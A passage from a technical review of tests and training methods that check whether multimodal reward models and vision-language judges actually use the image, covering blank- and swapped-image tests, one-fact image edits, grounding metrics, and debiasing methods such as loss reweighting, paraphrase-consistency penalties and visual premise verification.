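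| Model | Flips under rewording | Same answer with a grey image | Different answer with another patient's X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

MedGemma-27B would look more reliable than MedGemma-4B on a rewording test, because it flips its answer about half as often. But it also keeps its answer more often when the X-ray is missing or replaced with another patient's. Sadanandan and Behzadan describe this as a trade-off between stability and use of the image. CheXagent doesn't fit that description, because it flips most often but depends on the X-ray less than MedGemma-4B does.

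The ranking of the two MedGemma models by flip rate is also uncertain. Over a wider set of questions from the same hospital, with each paraphrase counted separately, the larger model flipped more often (10.6% versus 6.7%). A low flip rate can occur alongside weak use of the image, but these results don't show that one causes the other.

*GridWM-Judge* found a similar pattern in judges. It tested 13 vision-language models, and the weaker ones were stable because they gave nearly constant default verdicts. Stronger models tracked what happened in the simulated world, but harmless changes could alter their verdicts. In ROBORMBENCH, the scores of dedicated robot reward models barely moved when the instruction was paraphrased, and this stability may also come from nearly constant outputs.

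### Sorting answers by stability and use of the image

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, combined the two checks into a classification of individual answers.

| | Answer changes without the image | Answer stays the same without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to every paraphrase | Ideal | Dangerous |
| Different answer to at least one paraphrase | Fragile | Worst |

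They applied it to five versions of two medical models on two sets of X-ray questions. LLaVA-Rad flipped on only 1.5% of its 732 questions from PadChest, a Spanish dataset, but 98.5% of its answers were Dangerous and none were Ideal. Its accuracy was 82.6%, but answering "yes" to every PadChest question would have scored 81%.

Fine-tuning MedGemma-4B to give the same answer to paraphrased questions cut its flip rate on 98 balanced questions from 42.9% to 4.1%. But it also raised the share of Dangerous answers from 25.5% to 78.6%, even though the training always included the image.

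Across the ten combinations of model and dataset, the flip rate and the Dangerous share had a correlation of −0.89. Much of this correlation follows from the definitions, because an answer has to be consistent to count as Dangerous, so a model that flips on 82% of questions can't have a Dangerous share above 18%. A fairer measure is the share of *consistent* answers that stay the same when the image is removed. Recalculated this way from the published counts, the correlation is about −0.57, which is weak evidence with ten data points. The change in MedGemma-4B still appears under this measure, with the share rising from 45% to 82%.

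Answers categorized as "Ideal" can still be wrong. One fine-tuned version of MedGemma was right on 26.1% of its Ideal answers to PadChest questions and on 99.6% of its "Dangerous" ones, probably because it usually answered "yes" without the image and "yes" was usually correct. A Dangerous answer also doesn't prove that the model ignored the X-ray, since a model could examine the image and reach the answer it would have guessed anyway. LLaVA-Rad's probabilities did shift when the image was missing, but seldom far enough to turn a yes into a no. A reward model's numerical score would show such shifts, which is one advantage of testing scores rather than answers.

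### Removing the image

The blank-image test takes the least compute of the image tests because it needs only one more pass through the model. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) compared judges' accuracy with and without the image. Including the image raised accuracy by less than 3% on the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark and less than 5% on VL-RewardBench. The image did have some influence, since the judges' tendency to prefer the more informative answer was stronger without it.

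Accuracy can change little even when many rankings change. Suppose removing the image turns 20 correct rankings in 100 into wrong ones and 17 wrong rankings into correct ones. Accuracy falls by only three points, though the image affected 37 rankings. Counting the changed rankings pair by pair is therefore a better test. Even then, an unchanged ranking may mean only that the text and the image favoured the same answer, a problem that limited Li, Wen and colleagues' text-only tests.

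Large changes are ambiguous too, because a blank image is an unusual input. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) audited nine judges in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*. Four proprietary judges changed their verdicts on 77% of examples when the image was blank, but on only 57% when it came from a different example. Four open judges showed the opposite pattern, changing their verdicts on 24% of examples with a blank image and 41% with an image from a different example. The proprietary judges were evidently reacting in part to the absence of any picture, and that reaction is weak evidence of how carefully they check a picture when they have one.

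One remedy is to repeat the test with a different filler. *ASTERISM* (2026) did this for questions that involve several images. It replaced some of the images with uniform grey, keeping the number, order and size of the images the same, and measured what share of the benefit of seeing all the images a single visible image could provide. Across 23 models, the median share was 18% on questions designed to need several images and 78% on questions that an audit had rejected as too easy. When other questions' images replaced the grey, the figures were 14% and 65%. The gap between the two sets of questions was therefore not an artefact of the grey images, though the exact figures depended on the filler.

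### Correcting for guesses

A raw comparison of accuracy also gives the model credit for guessing. Ye and colleagues subtract the guessing rate before they calculate how much accuracy survives without the image:

blind retention = (accuracy without the image − chance) / (accuracy with the image − chance)

Suppose a judge ranks 60% of preference pairs correctly with the image and 55% without it. Random guessing would get 50%, so removing the image cuts the judge's margin above chance from ten points to five, for a blind retention of 0.50. The raw ratio of the two accuracies is 0.92, which suggests that the image hardly matters because the ratio doesn't subtract chance accuracy.

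Two benchmarks with similar raw ratios differed widely after the correction. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the raw ratios were 0.83 on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and 0.85 on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams. The corrected ratios were 0.27 and 0.66. These figures imply that the model's accuracy with images was only about 1.3 times the guessing rate on BLINK, compared with 1.8 times on MathVerse, so most of the accuracy it retained on BLINK was luck.

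The correction makes little difference for Li, Wen and colleagues' reward models. Their multimodal models still keep 88% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy on familiar data when the test images are missing.

The formula works badly when accuracy with the image is close to chance, because the denominator is then close to zero. It also depends on a sensible value for chance. A model that always answered "yes" to the PadChest questions would score 81%, so setting chance at 50% would badly understate the accuracy possible without the image.

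### Nine tests of judges

*MM-JudgeBias*, the benchmark behind the earlier results on padding and added descriptions, has the broadest set of image tests. Lee and colleagues built its 1,804 samples from images in 29 existing benchmarks. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the candidate questions, and 12 annotators rejected any that a reader could answer without the image. Three models of different strengths wrote the answers so that answer quality would vary.

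The study tested 26 judges, four of them both with and without extended reasoning, which makes 30 configurations. Each judge scored an answer from 1 to 10, then scored it again after a change to the question, the image or both. For changes that should lower the score, the measure is Bias-Deviation (BD), averaged over samples that started above 1:

BD = max(0, old score − new score) / (old score − 1)

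If an answer scores 8 with its proper image and 3 with a black one, BD is 5/7, or 0.71. Bias-Conformity (BC), the stability scale used earlier for added descriptions, measures the effect of changes that shouldn't affect the score. A BC of 1 means the score didn't change. Higher is better on both measures.

| Change | Proper response | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | lower score | 0.287 |
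| Question removed | lower score | 0.317 |
| Question removed and black image | lower score | 0.547 |
| Unrelated image | lower score | 0.516 |
| Unrelated question | lower score | 0.976 |
| Accurate description added to the question | same score | 0.856 |
| Irrelevant image added to a text-only task | same score | 0.905 |
| Image rotated, mirrored, recoloured or sharpened | same score | 0.835 |
| Keywords or the question printed on the image | same score | 0.874 |

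Judges cut the score almost as far as they could when the answer was unrelated to the question, but only about half as far when it was unrelated to the image. Comparing two pieces of text was apparently much easier for them than comparing text with an image.

The averages conceal very large differences between judges.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
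| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.982 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.751 | 0.904 | 1.000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.987 |
| o3 | 0.276 | 0.337 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 1.000 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.238 | 0.452 | 0.958 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.147 | 0.250 | 0.989 |

General ability doesn't explain the pattern, since o3 and GPT-5.1 were strong reasoning models. Size doesn't explain it either, because the 72-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-Critic did worse than the small one on both image tests. The newest models here date from late 2025, so the individual scores are weak evidence about current judges.

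Some of the low BD scores may be indistinguishable from zero. BD counts only drops in rating, so random variation alone produces a positive value. GPT-4.1 mini had a BD of 0.049 with a black image. Its ratings for an unchanged input had a variance of 0.5 between runs. If that variation is roughly bell-shaped, noise alone would give an answer that starts at 8 a BD of about 0.06.

The overall score, a plain average of the nine results, is a poor measure of grounding. A judge that gave every answer the same score would get 0 on the five BD tests and 1 on the four BC tests, or 0.44 overall. A judge that read the text perfectly but never used the image could reach 0.78, because it would fail only the black-image and unrelated-image tests. Only five of the 30 configurations scored higher than that.

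It is also unclear whether a black image *should* lower the score. The answer may well be right about the original image, and a judge that must give a number can't report that it is unable to tell. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with three judges that could reply "N/A". With a black image, GPT-5 mini did so 8.8% of the time, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking 16.1% and LLaVA-Critic-7B 4.9%. With the question missing as well, the rates rose to 87.3%, 95.6% and 20.1%. The first two judges were clearly able to abstain when they had only the answer, but they usually gave a score if they could also read the question.

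Question-answering models behave similarly. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 28 models on scientific questions with the images removed. Accuracy fell by 14.5 points on average, but few responses mentioned that the image was missing. The study rightly does not count every answer that left this out as a hallucination, since the text still contained clues and the prompt asked for an answer.

A scalar reward model cannot abstain, and its raw scores aren't comparable across images. Tests of these models should therefore compare the difference between two answers' scores before and after the image is changed.

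### Swapping the image

Replacing the image with an unrelated photograph tests whether the image's content matters, without the strangeness of a blank image. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the question requires adding up figures from a financial report, but the image shows elephants instead. The judge identified the picture as unrelated, treated this as irrelevant to the task, and assessed only the answer's internal consistency.

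However, a model can pass such a test just by detecting that elephants and a financial report are different subjects, without reading a single figure. Li, Fan and colleagues' caption-matching reward model shows how far a model can get by matching topics without checking details.

The choice of replacement image may explain why two studies seem to contradict each other. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning responded more to an unrelated image (0.905) than to a black one (0.556). Khanbayov and Kurban found the reverse for the same model: its verdicts changed on 33% of examples with a wrong image and 90% with a blank one. They took the wrong image from another example. If that example came from the same dataset, a chart would usually have replaced a chart, which is far more plausible than an unrelated image such as an elephant.

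The studies also used different measures. Lee and colleagues counted falls in the score, whereas Khanbayov and Kurban counted changes of verdict on a set of answers, some of them deliberately false. A false answer will usually still be false when the image is swapped for another, so the verdict on it should stay the same. In medicine, a correct answer often stays correct too, because another patient's X-ray often has the same correct answer. A swap test therefore requires knowing in advance what the right score would be after the swap.

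### Changing a fact in the answer

If a test keeps the image and makes the answer false, the score should fall. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) built a benchmark of such edits for evaluator models, including 105 substituted entities, 91 distorted attributes and 86 numerical errors in answers about images. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives examples of judges, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that gave high scores to fluent answers with miscounted objects or wrong colours. These examples were selected, so they show that the failure occurs but not how common it is.

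The test works only if the text doesn't reveal which version is false. POVID's pairs, which a text-only model ranked almost perfectly, would fail this condition. Leaks can be hard to find. Khanbayov and Kurban made a test from maps of the United States with one state highlighted. The question was what that state's capital is, and the false answers named the capital of another state. Judges without the map still detected almost every error.

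The answer's reasoning named the highlighted state, so anyone who knew the capitals could spot the mistake without the image. Removing the name from the reasoning didn't help, because the question also named the state. Removing it from the question didn't help either, because nearly all the false capitals were missing from the four multiple-choice options, and a judge could reject them on that basis alone. Requiring the false capital to be one of the options lowered the text-only detection rate to between 36% and 64%, depending on the judge, and left only 22 of the 48 examples.

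Without the image, a fair set of edits should leave a judge at chance. For pairs, chance is 50% if the judge never gives equal scores, and lower if it does:

chance of preferring the true answer = (1 − share of ties) / 2

A high detection rate on a set that passes this check is good evidence that the judge uses the image, but the rate doesn't measure the size of the preference. Li, Fan and colleagues found that a reward model can rank nearly every edited caption below the original and still choose badly among captions that differ in other ways.

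### Changing one fact in the image

The strictest test keeps every word the same and changes the picture so that the correct answer changes. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, a plot contains eight labelled points, and the question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest one. That point, K8, is at (−1, −1) in the first version of the plot and at (6, −1) in the second. The correct answer therefore changes from −1 to 6, and neither answer can be worked out from the question alone.

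The score is pair accuracy, the share of image pairs for which the model answers correctly for both images. A model that can't use the image gives the same answer for both and must be wrong about one, so it scores zero. Without images, Gemma-3 kept about three-quarters of its accuracy on ordinary open-ended questions and InternVL3-9B kept about half, but both scored zero on a set of paired plots. Ye and colleagues also include pairs in which the picture changes but the answer doesn't, to catch models that change their answer at any visible difference.

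The same measure works for preference pairs. A text-only reward model has an ordinary accuracy of 50% and a pair accuracy of zero on the two fence answers and two photographs. A model that ranked at random would be right for both images in a quarter of the image pairs.

Khanbayov and Kurban used this kind of test in their audit. For each example they wrote a piece of reasoning with one false claim about the image, such as that the tallest bar in a chart is blue, and then edited the image to make the claim true. Their measure subtracts the judge's reaction to a harmless re-encoding of the same image:

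net response = share of verdicts that change when the truth changes − share that change when only the image file does

They also measured how often each judge, given the original image, preferred the correct reasoning to the false version. The table gives averages over four datasets.

| Judge | Net response to the edited image | Error detection on the original image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 |
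| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | −0.01 | 0.48 |

Gemini-3.5-Flash, which they audited in August 2026, did best on both measures and is newer than any model in Lee and colleagues' study. VisualPRM-8B, the only trained reward model in the group, came second. That is mildly encouraging for specialised training, but it is only one model. The averages also weight two datasets of 16 and 22 examples the same as two with about 100 each.

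Every judge did better at detecting errors in the original image than at responding to the edited one. Khanbayov and Kurban argue that a low net response therefore doesn't show that a judge ignores the image, since the judge may have missed the edit. Under some assumptions about how a judge compares a claim with what it sees, they calculate how often this happens:

missed edits = error detection − net response − reaction to re-encoding

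The average for Gemini-3.5-Flash is 0.14. On the two larger datasets, the typical judge acted on only 54% of the edits to features it could read in the original.

In six of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset, the net response was below 0.20 although error detection was above 0.50. Khanbayov and Kurban call these certified false alarms. The most extreme was Llama-3.2-11B-Vision on the map questions, where it detected every error but had a net response of zero. Its average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 after the edits, but individual scores rarely crossed the threshold between the two verdicts, which is a good reason to keep the raw scores.

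"Certified" is a little strong for some of the others, because the argument requires a detection rate above what a text-only judge would achieve, and the audit gives no margins of error for individual rates. A rate slightly above one half on a small dataset could be luck. The term "false alarm" applies only to the claim that the judge never uses the image. If people can see that the bar has changed colour and the judge's verdict stays the same, the judge has still got the edited image wrong.

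An unchanged verdict also doesn't show where the failure occurred. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave three models pictures of animals with an abnormal number of legs. The models almost always failed to report the abnormal number. Yet when a separate decoder rebuilt the pictures from the models' final-layer image tokens, 93% to 98% of the reconstructions showed it. The information was still present in the final layer, but the models hadn't used it in their answers.

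Making suitable images is the main practical obstacle. Charts and maps are easy to edit exactly. Khanbayov and Kurban tried recolouring one object in ordinary photographs, as the fence example would require. After seven rounds of improvements, reviewers accepted only 70% of the edits, and the audit dropped that dataset. In more than half of the rejected images, the new colour wasn't noticeable.

These tests don't yet predict the errors that matter most in practice. When eight of the judges had to pick the best of several candidate responses about charts, they picked one with a false visual claim between 11% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, although it did poorly in the table, while VisualPRM-8B's rate was 42%. Eight judges are too few to rule out a relationship, but a good result on a grounding test doesn't guarantee good selections.

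### A protocol for one preference pair

Each test can miss problems that another would detect, so it makes sense to combine them. For the fence example, this takes two photographs that differ only in the colour of the fence, and four answers: one that mentions a red fence, one that mentions a blue fence, and a rewording of each. Scoring every answer with both photographs gives eight scores.

People should first check that the colour of the fence is the only visible difference between the photographs, and that each rewording is as accurate and as well written as the original. A text-only model should then be unable to tell which answers are true.

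The scores in this table are invented. Each cell gives the score for the original wording, then for the rewording.

| Photograph and answer | Grounded model | Text-only model | Unstable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red fence, answer mentions red (true) | 2.0, 1.9 | 1.2, 1.2 | 1.5, 0.3 |
| Red fence, answer mentions blue (false) | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.9, 1.1 |
| Blue fence, answer mentions red (false) | 1.4, 1.5 | 1.2, 1.2 | 0.7, 1.5 |
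| Blue fence, answer mentions blue (true) | 3.0, 2.9 | 0.8, 0.8 | 1.8, 0.6 |
| **Average lead of true answers over false ones** | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average change from rewording** | 0.1 | 0 | 0.85 |
| **Answer pairs ranked correctly with both photographs** | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The test in the last row compares each red-fence answer with each blue-fence answer and requires the right ranking with both photographs. Some of these four comparisons pair an original answer with a reworded one, which matters because a real policy won't phrase its true and false answers alike.

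The text-only model is the most stable of the three under rewording, and its ordinary accuracy is 50%. Only the results across both photographs show that it ignores the image. Swapping the photographs changes the unstable model's scores by 0.85 on average, so it would pass a test that checked only whether scores change. But the changes don't depend on which answer is true, so true answers score no higher on average than false ones.

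The grounded model gives every answer, even a false one, a higher score when it is paired with the image of the blue fence. This is not an error, because the test only measures how much higher true answers score than false answers for the same image.

If a model fails, three more checks help explain why. Scoring the answers with a blank image shows whether the text alone favours "red" or "blue". Re-encoding the photographs, or editing an irrelevant detail such as a patch of sky, shows how much the scores move when nothing important has changed. Repeating the test with larger or more obvious differences shows whether the original edit was too subtle for the model to detect. With a prompted judge, each answer also needs to be scored several times, and direct comparisons need to be run with the answers in both orders.

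One pair of photographs is weak evidence, because a model with random scores would rank all four answer pairs correctly with both photographs about once in 36 attempts. The protocol therefore needs a few hundred sets of photographs and answers, covering counts, positions and objects as well as colours. Four hundred sets would require 3,200 scores, which is a small job for a scalar reward model. Preparing and checking the photographs would take much longer.

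## Training and scoring methods that reduce reliance on text cues

If a reward model fails the fence test, its developers can change how much each training pair counts, change the pairs themselves, or check an answer's claims about the image before scoring it. Researchers have tried all three, with partial success. Most of the evidence is benchmark accuracy, which can improve even if the reward model's scores depend on the image no more than before.

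### Giving more weight to pairs that the text gets wrong

Li, Wen and colleagues train the multimodal reward model side by side with a text-only copy, like the one in their earlier tests. The copy picks up whatever cues the wording offers, so its errors point to the pairs where those cues fail. The method multiplies the main model's loss on each pair by a weight:

weight = text loss / (text loss + multimodal loss)

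Both are Bradley-Terry losses for that pair at that point in training. The algorithm treats the weight as a constant when computing the gradient, so the main model can't improve its objective by changing the weights. Developers discard the text-only copy after training, so scoring an answer takes the same amount of compute as before.

The table shows three cases. The last two columns show how strongly the pair affects the main model's training, using the factor σ(−m) from the Bradley-Terry gradient.

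| Text loss | Multimodal loss | Weight | Push without the weight | Push with the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

For the first pair, the text-only copy gives the correct ranking a probability of 30%, while the main model gives it 74%. For the third, these probabilities are 95% and 64%. Ordinary training would give the third pair more influence than the first. With the weights, the first pair has nearly six times as much influence as the third.

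A pair gets a low weight only when the text-only copy has a lower loss on it than the main model does. If both models rank a pair confidently from its wording, with losses of 0.01 each, the weight is 0.5. The method therefore probably works largely by making the main model slower to learn cues that the text-only copy has already learned.

Li, Wen and colleagues also give an approximate interpretation of the weight. Let H(Y|T) be the uncertainty about the label Y that remains once the text T is known, and H(Y|T,V) the uncertainty that remains once the image V is known too. If both models have learned as much as they can, their average losses approach these two quantities. Define ρ as the share of the remaining uncertainty that the image removes:

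ρ = (H(Y|T) − H(Y|T,V)) / H(Y|T)

Then H(Y|T,V) = (1 − ρ) × H(Y|T). Substituting this into the weight, and cancelling H(Y|T) from the top and bottom, gives

weight ≈ 1 / (1 + (1 − ρ)) = 1 / (2 − ρ)

The weight is 0.5 when the image adds nothing (ρ = 0) and 1 when the image settles the question (ρ = 1). In the first case in the table, the multimodal loss is a quarter of the text loss, so ρ is 0.75 and the formula correctly gives a weight of 0.8.

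The formula can't produce the weight of 0.1 in the third case, which would need a ρ of −8. Extra information can't increase uncertainty on average, so weights below 0.5 come from individual pairs or from a main model that still performs worse than its text-only copy. The approximation also fails when the text alone determines the label, because H(Y|T) is then zero, and POVID comes very close to this case. The formula explains why the weight should rise with the value of the image, but it doesn't describe much of what happens during training.

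The method raised average accuracy across the six out-of-distribution tests from 68.1% to 78.5%, removing about a third of the errors. In-distribution accuracy fell slightly, from 91.4% to 90.2%, as expected when a model relies less on cues that work there. The gap between the two roughly halved, from 23 points to 12. The out-of-distribution gain grew with model size, from 6.4 points at 2 billion parameters to 6.8 at 4 billion and 10.4 at 8 billion. The reward models also selected better answers from 64 candidates.

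SFD also fell in all six tests. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy gain, because SFD measures how much a model tends to fail where a text-only copy fails, and the training emphasises pairs that such a copy gets wrong.

Mislabelled pairs are a potential problem, since a wrong label can look like a case where the text cue failed. What happens depends on the error:

- If the label contradicts the image and the text favours neither answer, the text loss might be 0.69 and the multimodal loss 2.0. The weight is then 0.26, so the method gives less influence to a label that the image refutes.
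- If the label contradicts something obvious in the text, such as an answer that ignores the question, both losses might be 2.0. The weight is 0.5, five times that of the easy pair in the table.
- If the main model then begins to memorise the wrong label, its loss might fall to 0.5 while the text loss stays at 2.0. The weight rises to 0.8, which reinforces the mistake.

Li, Wen and colleagues trained for a single pass over the data, which limits memorisation. They do not discuss mislabelled pairs, but a simple test would be to reverse a known share of the training labels and check whether the weighted model loses more accuracy than the ordinary one.

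Weighting also can't add information that the dataset lacks. If the text cue and the image agree on every pair, no pair shows which one the model should follow when they disagree. If the text-only model had the same error rate on POVID's 16,336 training pairs as on held-out pairs, it would get only about 80 of them wrong by the end of training.

The largest omission is that Li, Wen and colleagues report no failure rate under rewording for the new models, even though such failures motivated the method. They also do not say whether any of the new models correctly ranks the edited pair from their stress test. Better accuracy on other datasets makes it plausible that the new models handle rewording better, but those datasets differ from the training data in many ways besides wording.

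### Training for equal scores on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues addressed rewording directly, in text-only reward models. Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrased every answer in HelpSteer2, a dataset of open-ended conversations with rated answers. They then trained a scalar model to minimise

(r(answer) − rating)² + α × (r(answer) − r(paraphrase))²

The loss has two terms. The first penalises the squared error between the model's score and the rating, and the second penalises the squared difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase, multiplied by a weight α of 10. If an answer scores 2.0 and its paraphrase 1.4, the second term adds 3.6 to the loss, while missing the rating by the same 0.6 adds 0.36.

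The table shows accuracy on the four parts of RewardBench, first for a model with ordinary training and then for one with the penalty. The last column is an estimate, calculated by subtracting the reported loss under paraphrasing from the original accuracy.

| Part | Original pairs | All *reWordBench* edits | Paraphrases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 | 88.6 → 89.1 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 | 64.0 → 60.0 |
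| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 | 72.8 → 75.0 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 | 81.7 → 79.4 |

The penalty also helped with edits the model had never trained on, such as typing errors and irrelevant text in the prompt. Across all edits, accuracy rose by three to four points in every category except safety. Adding the paraphrases as extra training examples, without the penalty, had a smaller effect. On ordinary chat, edits lowered accuracy by 15.3 points with standard training, 12.2 with the extra examples and 7.9 with the penalty.

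Accuracy on paraphrased pairs rose slightly on ordinary chat and safety, but fell on difficult chat and reasoning. The model with the penalty was also less accurate on the original pairs in all four parts, so a smaller drop does not always mean higher accuracy after the edits. On safety, the drop from edits shrank by 3.4 points, but accuracy before any edits was 5.7 points lower.

Wu and colleagues also used both models to select answers and to choose training data for a policy. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, acting as the judge, preferred the results from the model with the penalty in up to 59% of comparisons. The judge had also written the training paraphrases, so it may share some of the preferences that the penalty encouraged.

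For a multimodal reward model, this penalty alone could make matters worse. It would not penalize a model that ignored the image and gave every paraphrase the same score, but it would penalize one that checked the image carefully and scored two phrasings slightly differently. Only the first term can reward use of the image, and if a text cue predicts the ratings, the model can satisfy even that term without using the image. As described earlier, fine-tuning the medical model MedGemma-4B to give consistent answers to paraphrased questions made it far more likely to keep its answers when the X-ray was missing, which shows that the risk is real.

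Paraphrasing also leaves some shortcuts intact. It can remove a cue in the phrasing, such as an expression GPT-4V often uses, but if an answer mentions irrelevant buildings, a faithful paraphrase will too. Training the model to score paraphrases equally could then shift its reliance from style to irrelevant content, the kind of cue that Li, Wen and colleagues suspected in POVID.

A better objective also includes edits that should change the score. CROME (Causally Robust Reward Modeling), a 2025 method for text reward models, uses both kinds of edit. Some of its artificial pairs differ in a quality that matters, such as factual accuracy, and the model learns to prefer the better answer. Others differ mainly in irrelevant features, and the model learns to treat them as ties. In the fence example, the model would learn to prefer "red" to "blue" and to give equal scores to two ways of describing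 the red fence. The preference would still have to depend on the photograph, or the model could learn to prefer "red" whatever the image shows.

### Changing one fact to make the rejected answer

Li, Fan and colleagues use a simple program to corrupt captions that people wrote for photographs, making edits that should affect a reward model's score. Each pair contains the original caption and its corrupted version. No model writes either one, so the pair doesn't contrast one author's style with another's. The program built 22,000 pairs in ten seconds on a single processor core.

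Not every pair is a one-fact edit. The table gives the mix in the smaller of their two training sets, which has 15,000 pairs.

| Edit | Share of pairs | Length of rejected caption relative to chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Change one colour, number, size or spatial word | 50% | 1.00 |
| Change every such word | 15% | 1.00 |
| Replace the end with the end of another caption | 17% | 0.82 |
| Reorder the sentences and drop about 30% of them | 10% | 0.69 |
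| Use the caption of a different image | 8% | 1.10 |

Li, Fan and colleagues build their reward model by freezing a Qwen3-VL model and reading its hidden states at a layer below the top. They average these over the answer's tokens, and a linear head converts the average into a score. The head for the 2-billion-parameter model has 2,048 weights. Training the head takes about a thousandth of the computation of fine-tuning the whole model.

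The method uses human preferences only to choose the layer, based on accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench. That benchmark is therefore a development set, and the other two in the next table are fairer tests. MMRB2 is the successor to Multimodal RewardBench and covers image generation and editing as well as reasoning.

| Scorer | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head on the 32-billion-parameter model | 72.4 | 73.3 | 59.9 |
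| GPT-4o as a judge | 65.8 | 72.8 | 59.7 |
| The same 32-billion-parameter model as a judge | not tested | not tested | 64.6 |

The head clearly beats GPT-4o on VL-RewardBench and matches it on the other two benchmarks. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer reward models, such as the one in *You Only Judge Once*, score much higher on VL-RewardBench. Comparing the head with the same backbone used as a judge is more informative. The judge scored 4.7 points higher on the one benchmark where it was tested, so the frozen model could be capable of better judgements than the head gets from it. The head's advantage is speed, as with other scalar models.

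The lead on VL-RewardBench also comes from the hallucination pairs, which make up 60% of the benchmark. The 32-billion-parameter head scored 81.0% on these pairs, 66.3% on reasoning and 47.5% on general questions, the last being about the same as guessing. Training on the edited captions raised the 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy on hallucination pairs from 59.8% to 76.2%, but lowered it on general questions from 52.5% to 42.5%. Learning to detect wrong colours and numbers evidently does not teach a head to judge other aspects of an answer's quality.

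The one-fact edits may be the most useful part of the mix. A 2-billion-parameter head trained only on them scored 70.9% on VL-RewardBench, against 67.9% for one trained on the full mix, and the two scored nearly the same on Multimodal RewardBench. Changing every editable word, about 14 per caption, instead of one fact made the corrupted captions far easier to recognise but lowered the score on general questions from 63.0% to 54.7%. The comparison with the full mix doesn't isolate the effect of the one-fact edits, because removing the other edits also removed the differences in length. Each result also comes from a single training run.

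With a frozen backbone and 15,000 training pairs from each set, models trained on edited captions scored 2 to 5 points higher on VL-RewardBench than models trained on RLAIF-V, a set of preference pairs built to reduce hallucination. Most of that advantage disappeared when Li, Fan and colleagues trained the whole model on the RLAIF-V pairs. On questions that don't overlap with RLAIF-V, the fully trained model scored 72.7% and the head trained on one-fact edits scored 74.7%. The captions were also more than twice as long as the RLAIF-V answers, so the caption set contained more text for the same number of pairs.

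A model may be able to detect a one-fact edit from the text alone. Changing a motorcycle from black to purple makes the caption less plausible, and changing "two rings" to "three rings" can contradict a later sentence that describes one on the left and one on the right. High accuracy on edited captions could therefore come from checking the image or from spotting odd text. Testing the model on held-out edits with a blank image would distinguish the two.

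Li, Fan and colleagues also tested edits that keep the caption true. The 2-billion-parameter head scored the original higher in 51.2% of cases, so it does not penalise every altered caption. The untrained model's own text probabilities were higher for the original 91% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter head scored the original higher in only 29.1% of cases, so it usually favoured the edited version even though both captions were true. Even at 51.2%, the smaller head could be giving the two true captions very different scores, as long as it scores each one higher about equally often.

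As described earlier, the heads recognise corrupted captions but still do not reliably pick the most truthful of several ordinary ones. Retraining on the policy's own errors helped, but it lowered accuracy on VL-RewardBench.

### Checking visual claims before scoring

A different approach makes the claims about the image explicit and checks them one at a time. *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, Explicit Visual Premise Verification (EVPV). It works with process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. In one of the paper's examples, such a model gave a high score to a fluent step in a geometry solution, even though the step relied on a cylindrical hole that was not in the picture.

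In EVPV, the policy first attaches a checklist to its solution, giving the visual fact that each step relies on, such as "the radius is 2", or marking that there is none. A second model, the extractor, takes the image and question as input, but not the solution, and lists the relevant measurements, relations such as "parallel", and parts of a figure, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The extractor runs once per question, and the same list is used for every candidate solution.

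A matching program then gives each claim a support score p between 0 and 1. A claim with no matching fact gets 0, and one that the program can't interpret gets 0.5. The reliability of the whole solution is essentially the geometric mean of these scores:

reliability = exp(average of log(p + 0.000001))

The reliability determines a gate, which scales the reward for every step that relies on the image:

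gate = σ(10 × (reliability − 0.5))

step reward = gate × base reward, if the step relies on the image

step reward = base reward, if it does not

Base rewards run from −1 to 1. Suppose a solution makes three claims with support of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9. Its reliability is 0.92 and the gate is 0.98, so an image-based step with a base reward of 0.8 earns 0.79. If the last claim has no support, the reliability falls to 0.01 and the gate to 0.007. Every image-based step with a base reward of 0.8 then earns 0.006, even if its own claims are correct.

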